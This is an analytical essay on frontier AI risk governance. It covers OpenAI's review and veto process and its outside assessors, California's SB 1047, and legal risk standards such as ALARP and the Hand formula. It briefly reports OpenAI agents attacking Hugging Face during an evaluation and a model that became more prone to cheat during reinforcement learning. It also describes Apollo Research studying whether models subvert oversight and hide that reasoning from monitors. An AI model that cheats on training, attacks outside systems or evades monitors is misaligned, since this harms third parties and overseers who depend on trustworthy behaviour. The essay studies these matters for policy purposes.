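*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes in detail how OpenAI would review such a case. Someone else writes a dissenting report with an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team has to answer it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. OpenAI should also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if someone finds a new flaw that undermines the argument.

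An individual veto is stronger than a majority vote, but everyone who holds one works for OpenAI, and they decide how much risk is too much. The process also depends on staff being willing to object. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had co-led its safety cases programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the dismissals made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. Even if they did, a dissenting report is much less valuable when its author fears the consequences.

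Outside assessors now have a limited role. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four of them. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert oversight, whether strong tests can provoke them to do so, whether they have tried to do so during internal use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind such attempts.

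OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. This arrangement is better than the one for GPT-5.6 Sol, which let OpenAI block conclusions that relied on non-public information. Both thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) point out that this arrangement still falls short of the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

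The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they leave out internal deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, partly fills that gap. It requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to customers. OpenAI now also monitors all internal deployments in which a model uses tools.

### The case against earlier gates

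Earlier checks are expensive and can slow research. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models, and says the new security standards have brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Some of the delayed work was safety research, which needs access to the same models. A developer that stops training also stops producing intermediate versions it could study to learn whether the next model will be dangerous.

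The evidence is also weaker. Good behaviour in a small model may not carry over to a larger one, and later training may remove bad behaviour seen in an unfinished model. A rule that stopped every run after one bad result would therefore raise many false alarms. Anthropic took a similar position in August, saying its most capable models would not require a pause if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

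These are good objections to stopping every training run until someone proves it safe, but they are much weaker objections to less burdensome measures. Developers can disconnect a training environment from the internet without predicting how the finished model will behave, and a monitor can respond to what the model does. Under the cost rule, only long pauses need strong evidence, such as an escape that has already happened.

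A company that pauses alone still risks losing ground to competitors. OpenAI says that stopping work in September hurt its competitive position, and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. It has since proposed common capability limits, and each company would have to show that its safeguards are adequate before its models pass one, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning. They also might not reflect changes like those in the model behind the July attack, which became more prone to cheat during reinforcement learning, so a shared limit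 would need behaviour tests too.

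## The California bill that asked developers to mitigate risk, not eliminate it

Companies paused and cancelled releases in 2026 under their own policies. Two years earlier, California's legislature had passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have made much of this process a legal duty. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to test them for the ability to cause a catastrophe and to act on the results. Supporters and opponents disagreed about whether developers would have to reduce the risk or eliminate it, and the answer depended partly on the version of the bill.

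Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and from June it covered only those whose training computation cost more than $100 million. The harms it addressed were weapons that cause mass casualties, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do at least $500 million in damage, similar damage caused by a model acting on its own, and other harms of comparable severity.

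### Wiener's description of the duty

On 20 May, after weeks of argument on social media, Wiener (2024) explained in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* what he thought the bill required. Developers would test their models using the best methods available. If the tests showed a material risk of a specific catastrophe, developers would have to take reasonable steps to "mitigate (not eliminate)" that risk. He wrote that reducing the risk to zero would be impossible. He had also rejected proposals to make developers automatically liable for any damage, to require a licence before release, and to let members of the public sue.

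Wiener wanted the bill to focus on marginal risk, with tools like Google as the baseline. The final text excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. In the earlier example of 1,000 would-be weapon makers, the developer would probably not have been responsible for harm caused by the five who would succeed with search engines and textbooks. Information available only from other large models did not count as available elsewhere, so a developer could not have justified a dangerous release by pointing to another company's model.

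Wiener's formula leaves out part of the duty, because versions of the bill from before and after his letter also prohibited releasing a model if an "unreasonable risk" remained. A developer that had taken every reasonable step and still faced such a risk could not have released the model. The duty was therefore to reduce the risk to a reasonable level, which is more demanding than taking some reasonable steps but still allows some risk to remain.

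### How the wording changed

The California Legislature amended the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) ten times between 20 March and 22 August, according to the bill's version history. Four of its versions show how the standard developed.

| Version | Operative words | What a worrying test result meant |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | The developer stayed under the full set of duties, and could release only with reasonable safeguards and no remaining unreasonable risk |
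| 5 June | "provide reasonable assurance" that the model has no hazardous capability | The same |
| 20 June | A safety protocol gives "reasonable assurance" against an "unreasonable risk" | The full duties applied whatever the result, and an unreasonable risk barred release |
| Final, August | "reasonable care" to avoid an "unreasonable risk" | The developer had to take reasonable care to add appropriate safeguards, and an unreasonable risk barred release |

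The California Legislature's original *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) would have required developers to decide before training whether they could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, a developer had to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, allowing for a safety margin and later modifications to the model.

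Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons. Under this version of the bill, a developer in that position could not have made the determination. It would have had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, follow a written safety protocol and certify its compliance every year. Before release, it would also have had to add reasonable safeguards to prevent people from using the dangerous capability to cause a catastrophe. It could still have released the model if no unreasonable risk remained. Anthropic released Opus 4 with extra protections, which is close to what this version required.

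By the time of Wiener's letter, the legislature had renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption". Wiener told developers in the letter that they were "in the clear" if testing showed no signs of extremely hazardous capabilities. The bill was stricter. The exemption still required developers to reasonably exclude the possibility of such capabilities, and a weak test might find no signs of them without doing that.

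The June version of the bill replaced those words with "reasonable assurance", which it defined as not meaning "full certainty or practical certainty". Tests could meet this standard, though they could never provide certainty. A small remaining chance of danger, such as the 2.4% in the earlier example, would not by itself have ruled out the exemption. But the text set no numerical limit, so a developer could not have known whether 6.9% was acceptable.

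Two weeks later, amendments removed the exemption and applied the duties to every developer of a covered model, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The reasonable assurance now concerned the model's risk instead of its capabilities, which in effect replaced a capability threshold with an unquantified risk threshold. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), which summarised the bill in July, listed the same reasonable assurance among the duties before training.

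In August the California Legislature changed the bill's standard from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", which depends on how sensibly the developer behaved rather than how strong its evidence is. The final text required a developer to assess whether its model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. The developer then had to take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place. The testing procedure could take safeguards into account, so a dangerous capability did not by itself prevent a release.

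A separate provision banned releasing a model with an unreasonable risk, and it did not mention care. A careful developer that misjudged the risk might therefore still have broken the law, although a court would have had to decide how the two provisions fit together.

The same duties applied before a company used a model internally for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, so these duties would not have applied to that use. Other parts of the bill might have applied, such as the requirement to have reasonable cybersecurity protections before training began. The bill also required developers to tell the state attorney general within 72 hours about an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

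### Whether the bill demanded a guarantee

In June, the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, from a group of think tanks and advocacy organisations, said that the limited duty exemption "would require developers to guarantee that their models cannot be misused". The letter calls this requirement unreasonable for a general-purpose technology, especially before training has begun. The International Center for Law & Economics (2024), whose director of innovation policy signed the letter, also published it.

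The claim that the exemption required a guarantee was wrong. The letter mentions the $100 million cost threshold, which the legislature added on 5 June, and that version of the bill said that reasonable assurance did not mean certainty. It also made the exemption optional, so a developer that could not give the assurance could still train and release its model under the other duties. A developer that claimed the exemption by mistake but in good faith had some protection if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied with those duties.

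The coalition had a better argument about timing. Before training, a developer can test only smaller or earlier models, so it would often have been unable to give the assurance and would have had to accept the full duties. One of these was not to start training if there was an unreasonable risk that the finished model's hazardous capabilities would cause a catastrophe. This required much less than a guarantee of safety, but developers would still have had to make a difficult forecast.

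The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert*, an August appeal to legislators posted on the website of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), made a similar objection to the amended bill. It compared developers to engine makers who must guarantee that nobody will ever use their engines to build an unreasonably dangerous car, and who are automatically liable if somebody does.

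The final bill would have held developers liable only if the attorney general proved a violation. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how it compared with similar developers, and how rigorously it investigated the risks. The bill also excluded harms that the developer had not caused or materially enabled by creating, storing, using or releasing a model.

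The burden described in the engine comparison is real, because developers remained responsible for some versions of their models that other people had modified. Zvi's *Guide to SB 1047* explains that the original developer stayed responsible if somebody spent less than $10 million on further training. A developer that published its weights would have had to consider whether a stranger could cheaply remove the refusals or add dangerous knowledge. It might therefore have had to withhold the weights of a model that it could safely offer as a monitored service. Mozilla (2024) warned on 8 August that parts of the bill would harm researchers, academics and small businesses that depend on open-source technology.

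The chamber also asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if its developer could not rule out a catastrophe. The bill's final text allowed for this, since it prohibited release only when the risk was unreasonable. It also required the developer's annual statement to the attorney general to assess the risk that its protocol would not be enough to prevent critical harm, which would make little sense if the bill allowed only zero risk. The chamber's question was harder to dismiss if read as a complaint about vagueness, because the text did not say what probability of mass casualties would be reasonable.

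### A vague duty that already existed

Wiener responded to complaints that the bill was vague by arguing that developers already had a vaguer duty. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) notes that existing California law makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill". If a model of any size helped cause an injury, the injured person could already sue its developer. Wiener argued that the bill would clarify what care required by pointing developers to industry practice and NIST standards.

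In July, Wiener (2024) replied to two opponents of the bill, the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He described the bill's liability as much narrower than existing liability, because only the attorney general could sue, and only if a developer of a covered model failed to test or mitigate and a catastrophe followed. He also rejected the claim that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee misuse. The criminal penalty was for perjury, which requires a deliberate lie.

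Wiener was right that the bill did not invent the duty of care, but his reply was incomplete in three ways. An ordinary negligence claim for damages usually follows an injury, while the bill would have imposed duties before anyone was hurt. As Wiener acknowledged in his May letter, the attorney general could also have acted on an imminent threat to public safety, before any catastrophe. And the bill's duties added to existing ones, so a developer that met them all could still have faced a negligence claim. The bill would have made the expected precautions clearer, but developers would still have faced the existing uncertainty about negligence.

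Some complaints that the bill was vague had little support in its text. The chamber objected that "critical harm" was broad enough to include automated phishing, in which a model sends fraudulent messages. Phishing would have qualified only in extreme cases, such as an attack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or $500 million in damage. The category of other grave harms "of comparable severity" was less precise.

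### Whether reasonable steps were enough

The opposite objection is that reasonable steps could leave too much risk. One factor in judging reasonable care was how a developer's protocol compared with those of similar companies. If the whole industry was careless, a developer could point out that it was no worse than the others. Company frameworks later scored poorly, so matching them would have been weak evidence of safety. But a court could still have found an ordinary protocol inadequate, because under the bill each factor was relevant but not conclusive.

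A developer would not have needed anyone outside the company to approve its judgement before release. From 2026, it would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the law, but the developer itself would have assessed the remaining risk. It would have had up to 30 days after a new model was first used to send its statement to the attorney general. If the judgement was wrong, the state might have learned of it too late, particularly if the developer had published the weights.

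The fines were also small compared with the possible harm. For a first violation, the maximum was 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $10 million for a model trained with $100 million of computing power. That is a fifth of the $50 million that safeguards cost in the earlier example. The attorney general could also seek damages, which might be far larger, but a company that expects to go bankrupt after a catastrophe has less reason to worry about them.

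Supporters thought liability would still influence release decisions. The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* argues that if the prospect of liability makes a release no longer worthwhile, the developer must believe that the risk of catastrophe is too high. This is plausible if the developer trusts the courts, but a developer might also hold back a safe model because it fears a mistaken verdict. The letter's stronger argument is that careful companies are at a competitive disadvantage when their rivals can skip precautions. Anthropic later gave a similar reason for abandoning its pledge to pause.

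### The August amendments and the veto

The other late changes also made the bill less strict. The final text no longer required developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. It dropped the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office that would have reviewed those certifications, but kept a board to oversee updates to the definition of a covered model. It also limited fines against developers over their models to violations that caused actual harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. The June version would have let the attorney general seek such fines without showing either.

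The Senate had passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed the final bill by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved it by 30 to 9 the next day, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, on Kris Yotam's wiki. Eight organisations, including the Chamber of Progress and NetChoice, then asked Governor Gavin Newsom to reject it. They claimed in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* that the bill would do "nothing to advance California's lead in AI".

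Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered models based on their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system.

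Senator Scott Wiener said in a statement that Newsom's veto message criticised the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. The two criticisms are compatible, because a law can cover too few models and too many uses of each one. Newsom's point about cost was sound. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, a model with the same capabilities as one that cost $100 million to train would cost about $58 million six months later, and the bill would not cover it. The final text let a state agency change the computing threshold starting in 2027, but the agency could adjust the $100 million minimum only for inflation.

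Newsom's point about settings is weaker for the harms this bill addressed, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even if its developer sells it for office work. He vetoed the bill mainly over which models and uses the law should cover, so the veto did not settle how much catastrophic risk a developer should have to remove.

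## How much risk reduction is enough

Long before frontier models existed, legislators, judges and engineers had to decide how much risk to remove from food dyes, barges, coal mines and aircraft. Their answers range from removing the risk entirely to checking only that the benefits outweigh it.

### A ban on any cancer risk

Congress chose to eliminate cancer risk from food additives. Under the Delaney Clause of 1958, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, "no additive shall be deemed to be safe" if it causes cancer in people or animals, regardless of the size of the risk or the additive's benefits.

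A 1960 law applied the same rule to colour additives, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to make an exception for tiny risks. According to Cane, in *Public Citizen v. Young*, the FDA considered any lifetime risk below one in a million too small to matter, so it approved two dyes with cancer risks of one in 19 billion and one in nine million. If everyone on Earth had used the first dye, the expected number of cancers would have been less than one. In 1987 a federal appeals court reluctantly ruled that the law allowed no such exception. Armstrong and Dunaif, in *Food Additive Reform*, describe a later case in which the FDA had to ban six synthetic flavours it knew were safe, after a petition claimed that extremely high doses had caused cancer in laboratory rodents.

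A rule that requires eliminating a risk doesn't depend on an estimate of how likely the harm is, so a manufacturer can't get around it with a favourable estimate. Such a rule is practical when a substitute exists, since a food company can usually replace a dye and go on selling the food. But an AI developer may have no substitute for a skill that both defenders and attackers want, so eliminating the risk would mean not releasing the model.

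### Why "safe" need not mean "risk-free"

In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether a general duty to keep workplaces safe requires eliminating all risk. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit for benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia at high exposures, from 10 parts per million of workplace air to 1. OSHA presumed that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe unless proven otherwise, so its policy was to set the lowest limit industry could feasibly meet.

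The Court struck down the new limit. Justice Stevens, in an opinion that three other justices joined on this point, wrote that "safe" does not mean "risk-free". Driving a car carries some risk, but few people would call it unsafe. Before setting a standard, OSHA had to find that workers faced a significant risk and that a change in practices could reduce it. Without this requirement, OSHA could have imposed enormous costs to regulate any of thousands of suspected carcinogens, with little or no benefit to workers.

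Stevens gave only rough guidance on what counts as significant. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly inhaling petrol vapour might be. The two examples differ by a factor of a million. An industry witness had estimated that the old benzene limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers, or a yearly risk of about 1 in 90,000 per worker. Stevens did not say whether this risk was significant, but he objected that OSHA had not decided either.

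Only two justices joined Stevens in the part of the opinion on the burden of proof. The three would have required OSHA to show that a significant risk was more likely than not. OSHA could have met that burden by showing that a risk of death of, say, one in a thousand probably existed, without showing that any death was likely. It could have used cautious assumptions with reputable scientific support. A year later, in its cotton dust decision, the U.S. Supreme Court held that once OSHA had found a significant risk, it could require as much protection as was feasible without having to weigh costs against benefits.

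A similar first step for AI would keep regulators from demanding expensive safeguards on every model that knows some chemistry. But it could also block action on a finding like Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4, since a developer that can't rule out a danger hasn't shown that the danger is more likely than not. The benzene decision interpreted one statute, so legislators could assign the burden of proof differently for AI. Under American food law, for example, the FDA must refuse a new additive unless the data show that it is safe.

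### Reasonable care and gross disproportion

The best-known formula for reasonable care comes from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner was negligent if

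B < P × L

When a precaution removes only part of the risk, its cost is compared with the expected loss it prevents, as in the earlier rule for triggers.

ALARP requires more precaution than the Hand formula. It comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 English Court of Appeal case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. *ALARP "at a glance"*, guidance for inspectors at Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), quotes the court's test. The owner has to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only by showing "a gross disproportion between them". In HSE's examples, spending £1 million to save five people from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 would not.

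Most cases fall between these two, and neither the courts nor HSE have set a general formula for them. HSE reports some rules of thumb, which its nuclear inspectors took from evidence to a 1987 inquiry into a power station. A precaution could cost up to three times its benefit and still be required where the risk is to workers, up to twice where the risk to the public is low, and up to ten times where it is high. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, on major industrial accidents, adds that the judgement should reflect the possibility of many people dying at once, which is a reason to use a high multiple for catastrophic AI risks. The British nuclear regulator, ONR, ignores whether a company can afford a precaution, so under its approach a start-up would have to meet the same standard as a large developer.

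Inspectors usually decide these cases by checking whether a company follows recognised good practice. A new technology may not have any, so inspectors then compare the risk directly with the sacrifice needed to reduce it. HSE accepts that some harm will still happen, because the only way to remove a risk entirely is to stop the activity.

### A fixed ceiling

Aviation engineers design to a numerical limit on the risk of catastrophic failure. *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, calls for aircraft designs in which catastrophic failures are "extremely improbable". The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how engineers turn such a goal into a number. They start from a target of less than one accident per 10 million flying hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. They then assume that about 100 different failures could each cause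 a fatal accident and divide the target by 100, so each failure may happen at most once in a billion flying hours. At that limit, an aircraft flying nonstop for a year would have about a 1 in 114,000 chance of each type of failure.

HSE also uses ceilings, and combines them with ALARP. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as normally unacceptable whatever the benefits, and a yearly risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, the company must reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable. The benzene witness's estimate of 1 in 90,000 falls in this range.

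HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. At a major industrial site, it considers the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Several US texts on AI use a similar number of deaths to define a catastrophe, without specifying a tolerable frequency.

The ceiling of 1 in 5,000 came from a study of industrial plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. It is therefore based on a political decision about one place. HSE calls its limits guidelines and warns that this one may not suit very different kinds of hazard. An AI regulator could copy the method but would need its own political decision about the number.

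### Benefit against risk

The *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill by Representative Jay Obernolte dated 22 July 2026, compares a model's risk with its benefits rather than with the cost of precautions. It defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as mitigation "adequate to ensure that the anticipated benefits of a frontier model" in commerce "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk". The comparison must account for the probability and size of both. Independent verifiers would use this definition as their benchmark for the largest developers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office.

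This is the only one of the five standards that directly compares a world with the model to a world without it. But the definition doesn't include the cost of mitigation. If a model's benefits already outweigh its risk, the developer meets the definition without any mitigation, even if a cheap safeguard would remove most of the danger. The bill would impose other duties, but this definition determines how much mitigation is enough.

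The comparison is also lopsided because it weighs all anticipated benefits against only catastrophic risks. Ordinary fraud would not count against a model, even if the model enabled a great deal of it. Since the benefits are "anticipated", an optimistic forecast could justify a larger risk.

### One model under five standards

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that would cost $100 billion, and provides benefits worth $500 million a year. The expected loss is $100 million a year. Safeguard package A costs $5 million a year and cuts the chance to 1 in 5,000, which lowers the expected loss to $20 million. Adding package B costs another $30 million and cuts the chance to 1 in 10,000, which lowers the expected loss to $10 million.

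| Standard | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Some risk remains even with A and B | No release |
| Hand formula | A prevents $80 million of loss for $5 million, and B prevents $10 million for $30 million | Release with A |
| ALARP with a factor of 10 | B may cost up to $100 million, ten times the loss it prevents | Release with A and B |
| Ceiling of 1 in 100,000 a year | The chance with A and B is ten times too high | No release |
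| Bare benefit test | $500 million of benefit is more than $100 million of expected loss | Release without A or B |

The same model could therefore be illegal, legal with safeguards or legal without them, depending on the test. The benefit test gives the strangest result, because it would let the developer leave out A even though A would prevent $16 of expected loss for every dollar spent. At this level of benefit, the test would allow a model without safeguards even if its yearly chance of causing a catastrophe were just below 1 in 200.

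The benefit test can also be stricter than the Hand formula. If the model's benefits were worth only $5 million a year, it would fail the benefit test because the expected loss remaining after A and B would be $10 million. The developer could still release it with A under the Hand formula, which covers only precautions.

In the original example, the Hand formula gives the best financial result. After subtracting expected losses and the cost of safeguards, the model is worth $475 million a year with A, $455 million with A and B, and $400 million with neither. Adding B, as ALARP requires, lowers the model's value by $20 million a year and halves the remaining chance of a catastrophe. That isn't worth it if $100 billion is the full cost of the catastrophe, but it may be if that figure omits some of the harm.

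The ALARP result depends on the factor. With a factor of three, B's cost would exactly equal the maximum, and with a factor of two, the developer wouldn't have to add B. The Hand result depends on how a court groups the precautions. Together, A and B cost $35 million and prevent $90 million of expected loss, so they pass as a bundle. Judging them separately is more sensible, because most of that benefit comes from A.

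A ceiling can require very expensive safeguards without forbidding the release. Suppose a third package costs $200 million and cuts the chance from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. It prevents only $9 million of expected loss, so ALARP with a factor of 10 would not require it. Under the ceiling, the developer would have to buy it to release the model, but the release would still be worthwhile because $264 million of yearly value would remain.

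HSE's combination avoids the worst results of both approaches. If the catastrophe would kill at least 50 people, the unmitigated model's risk is well above HSE's industrial ceiling of 1 in 5,000. Package A lowers the risk to that ceiling, and ALARP with a factor of 10 then requires B. A developer can't use profit to justify a risk above the ceiling, and one whose risk is just below it must still add every further safeguard whose cost isn't grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

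### When nobody knows the probability

The worked example assumes the developer knows the chance of a catastrophe. The next table uses different starting risks and keeps everything else the same, including the share of the risk each package removes.

| Yearly risk before mitigation | Hand formula | ALARP with a factor of 10 | Ceiling of 1 in 100,000 | Bare benefit test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | A and B | A and B | No release | A |
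| 1 in 1,000 | A | A and B | No release | Neither |
| 1 in 100,000 | Neither | A | Release with neither | Neither |

Three experts who each believed a different one of these estimates would disagree about almost every decision. They would all agree only under a standard that requires eliminating the risk, because that standard does not depend on how probable the risk is.

A developer may need to act before it resolves its uncertainty about the risk. Suppose it thinks the three estimates are equally likely. The average risk is then about 1 in 270, much closer to the highest estimate than to the lowest. At that level, B prevents about $37 million of expected loss, so even the Hand formula requires it. The bare benefit test still requires nothing, because the expected loss of $367 million is below the $500 million benefit.

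The answer also depends on who has the burden of proof. Under ALARP, a company that wants to omit a safeguard has to justify the omission, and HSE recommends that it vary its assumptions to check whether its conclusion still holds. The developer in this example could not omit B, because B is required at two of the three risk levels. Under the three justices' approach in the benzene case, the government would first have to show that a significant risk was more likely than not. When uncertainty is deep, who has the burden of proof may matter more than which formula is used.

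A ceiling is hard to verify when the probability is unknown. AI developers have nothing like aviation's long record of flights, so a developer could claim to meet a limit of 1 in 100,000 and nobody could check. A regulator that adopts such a limit would also have to specify what evidence is good enough, such as a safety case that outsiders have reviewed.

### Extreme losses and people who gain nothing

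The Hand formula, ALARP's cost comparison and the benefit test all multiply probability by loss. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $100 billion therefore counts the same as a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of losing $100 trillion. Many people would consider the second much worse, because a society can recover from the first loss but might not recover from the second. HSE criticises such comparisons for setting no upper limit on risk, and believes some consequences are too extreme to accept however unlikely they are.

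Economists usually discount later harms, which makes this problem worse. HSE uses an effective rate of 1.5% a year for health and safety benefits. At that rate throughout, a death in 100 years would count for less than a quarter of a death today. HSE applies lower rates after 30 years, which reduces this effect. It also acknowledges that there is no generally agreed weight for the fear of irreversible harm to future generations.

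A further objection is that the trade-off is unfair, because the $500 million of benefits in the example goes mostly to the developer and its customers, while the catastrophe could hit anyone. The benefits would take 200 years to add up to one $100 billion loss, so the developer could not realistically promise to compensate the victims. The *Model Code for the Management of Risk Issues*, which covers hazards in Britain's process industries, says that benefits and harms often fall on different groups, so somebody has to judge for the public as a whole. Parliament and HSE make that judgement for industrial hazards in Britain, but for frontier models it is still left mostly to the developer.

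HSE's limits on individual risk are meant to prevent unfairness, which is why the limit for the public is ten times stricter than the one for workers. But they do little to limit the risk of most catastrophes. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 10,000 people in a country of 300 million. Each person's annual risk is 1 in 30 million, far below the one-in-a-million level that HSE finds broadly acceptable. A regulator that considered only individual risk would approve this model, even though it would be expected to cause such a disaster about once in a thousand years. A rule for AI therefore also needs a limit on the probability of the event itself, like the one HSE sets for accidents that kill 50.

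### Many developers and a rising baseline

Limiting the risk from each model doesn't limit the total risk from all models. If ten models each had packages A and B and their risks were independent, the yearly chance of a catastrophe would be about 1 in 1,000, as high as for one model with no safeguards.

Aviation avoids this by setting the total acceptable risk first and then dividing it among possible failures. A regulator could try the same with AI, dividing the total among developers, but aircraft designers know roughly how many failures to account for, and nobody knows how many developers there will be. Every new entrant would shrink the others' shares. Some developers would also be outside the regulator's jurisdiction, so worldwide risk could exceed the total even if every domestic company kept to its share.

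Measuring only marginal risk leads to a different problem. Suppose two rivals release equally capable models, and criminals who want help with a weapon need only one. Once both are on sale, withdrawing either model alone would not reduce the risk, so each company can truthfully claim that its own marginal risk is zero, even though together they are responsible for the whole risk. Marginal risk alone is therefore a poor basis for a rule that binds both companies.

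The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this by excluding from its definition of catastrophic risk information that is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". As under SB 1047, a developer could compare its model with a textbook but not with a rival's chatbot. The bill is less clear about help with weapons that goes beyond information, where it covers assistance "that is not publicly available". A developer might argue that a rival's published model had made such help available. The narrower wording of the exclusion suggests that Congress should reject that argument, but it would be better to say so in the text.

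Fixing the baseline in this way has a drawback. If anyone can download an equally capable model without safeguards, a filter on a commercial service may inconvenience customers while preventing little harm. In the worked example, suppose that 95% of the harm that A would prevent happens anyway because attackers switch to the free model. A then prevents only $4 million of expected loss but costs $5 million, so the Hand formula no longer requires it. ALARP with a factor of 10 still does. Defenders of marginal risk are right that the filter has become much less useful.

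The argument that attackers could switch to a similar free model is weaker in two respects. First, attackers rarely switch completely, since the free model may be less capable or harder to use, and developers are tempted to exaggerate how similar it is. Second, the argument applies only to misuse. If a model attacks outsiders on its own initiative, a rival's equally dangerous model adds to that harm. A developer should therefore not count its rivals' models in its favor when it assesses its own model's conduct.

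### When the loss could be extinction

The case for nearly eliminating the risk is much stronger if a model could cause human extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from the accident, compensate victims or tighten the limit. Regulators in other fields can do all three. In the benzene case, Stevens relied partly on the ability to correct a limit later, suggesting that OSHA could monitor workers at lower exposures and reduce the limit if it had set it too high.

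Even a test that only requires a model's benefits to exceed its expected harm becomes extremely strict when the harm is human extinction. Suppose a society values preventing one death at $10 million. The deaths of 8 billion people would then be a loss of $80,000 trillion, not counting anyone who might have lived later. A model that brings $500 million of benefits a year would pass only if its yearly chance of causing extinction were no higher than 1 in 160 million. No safety test could demonstrate a chance that low, so the developer would need an argument that the model can't cause extinction, or would have to keep it off the market.

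HSE's individual limits are also relevant, because each person's risk of dying in an extinction equals the probability of the extinction. The yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that remains under packages A and B in the worked example would put every person on Earth at HSE's limit for the public. Most would never have agreed to the risk, and many would never have used the model.

The first difficulty with requiring developers to eliminate a risk is deciding what finding should trigger the requirement. Almost any advance in AI could contribute to extinction through some imaginable chain of events, just as almost any carcinogen might cause one more cancer at a tiny dose. If a mere possibility were enough, the rule would forbid almost every advance. The benzene decision suggests first requiring a finding that there is a credible route from the model to the catastrophe. Because the loss would be total,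 legislators could reasonably accept much weaker evidence for that finding than "more likely than not".

The other reply is that withholding a model has downsides and doesn't remove the risk from other developers' models. Suppose those models create a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction each year, and releasing one more would add 1 in 10,000. Withholding it would avoid only about 9% of the combined risk. If the new model helped defenders reduce the risk from the others by more than 10%, releasing it would make extinction less likely, so a developer that cared only about avoiding extinction should release it.

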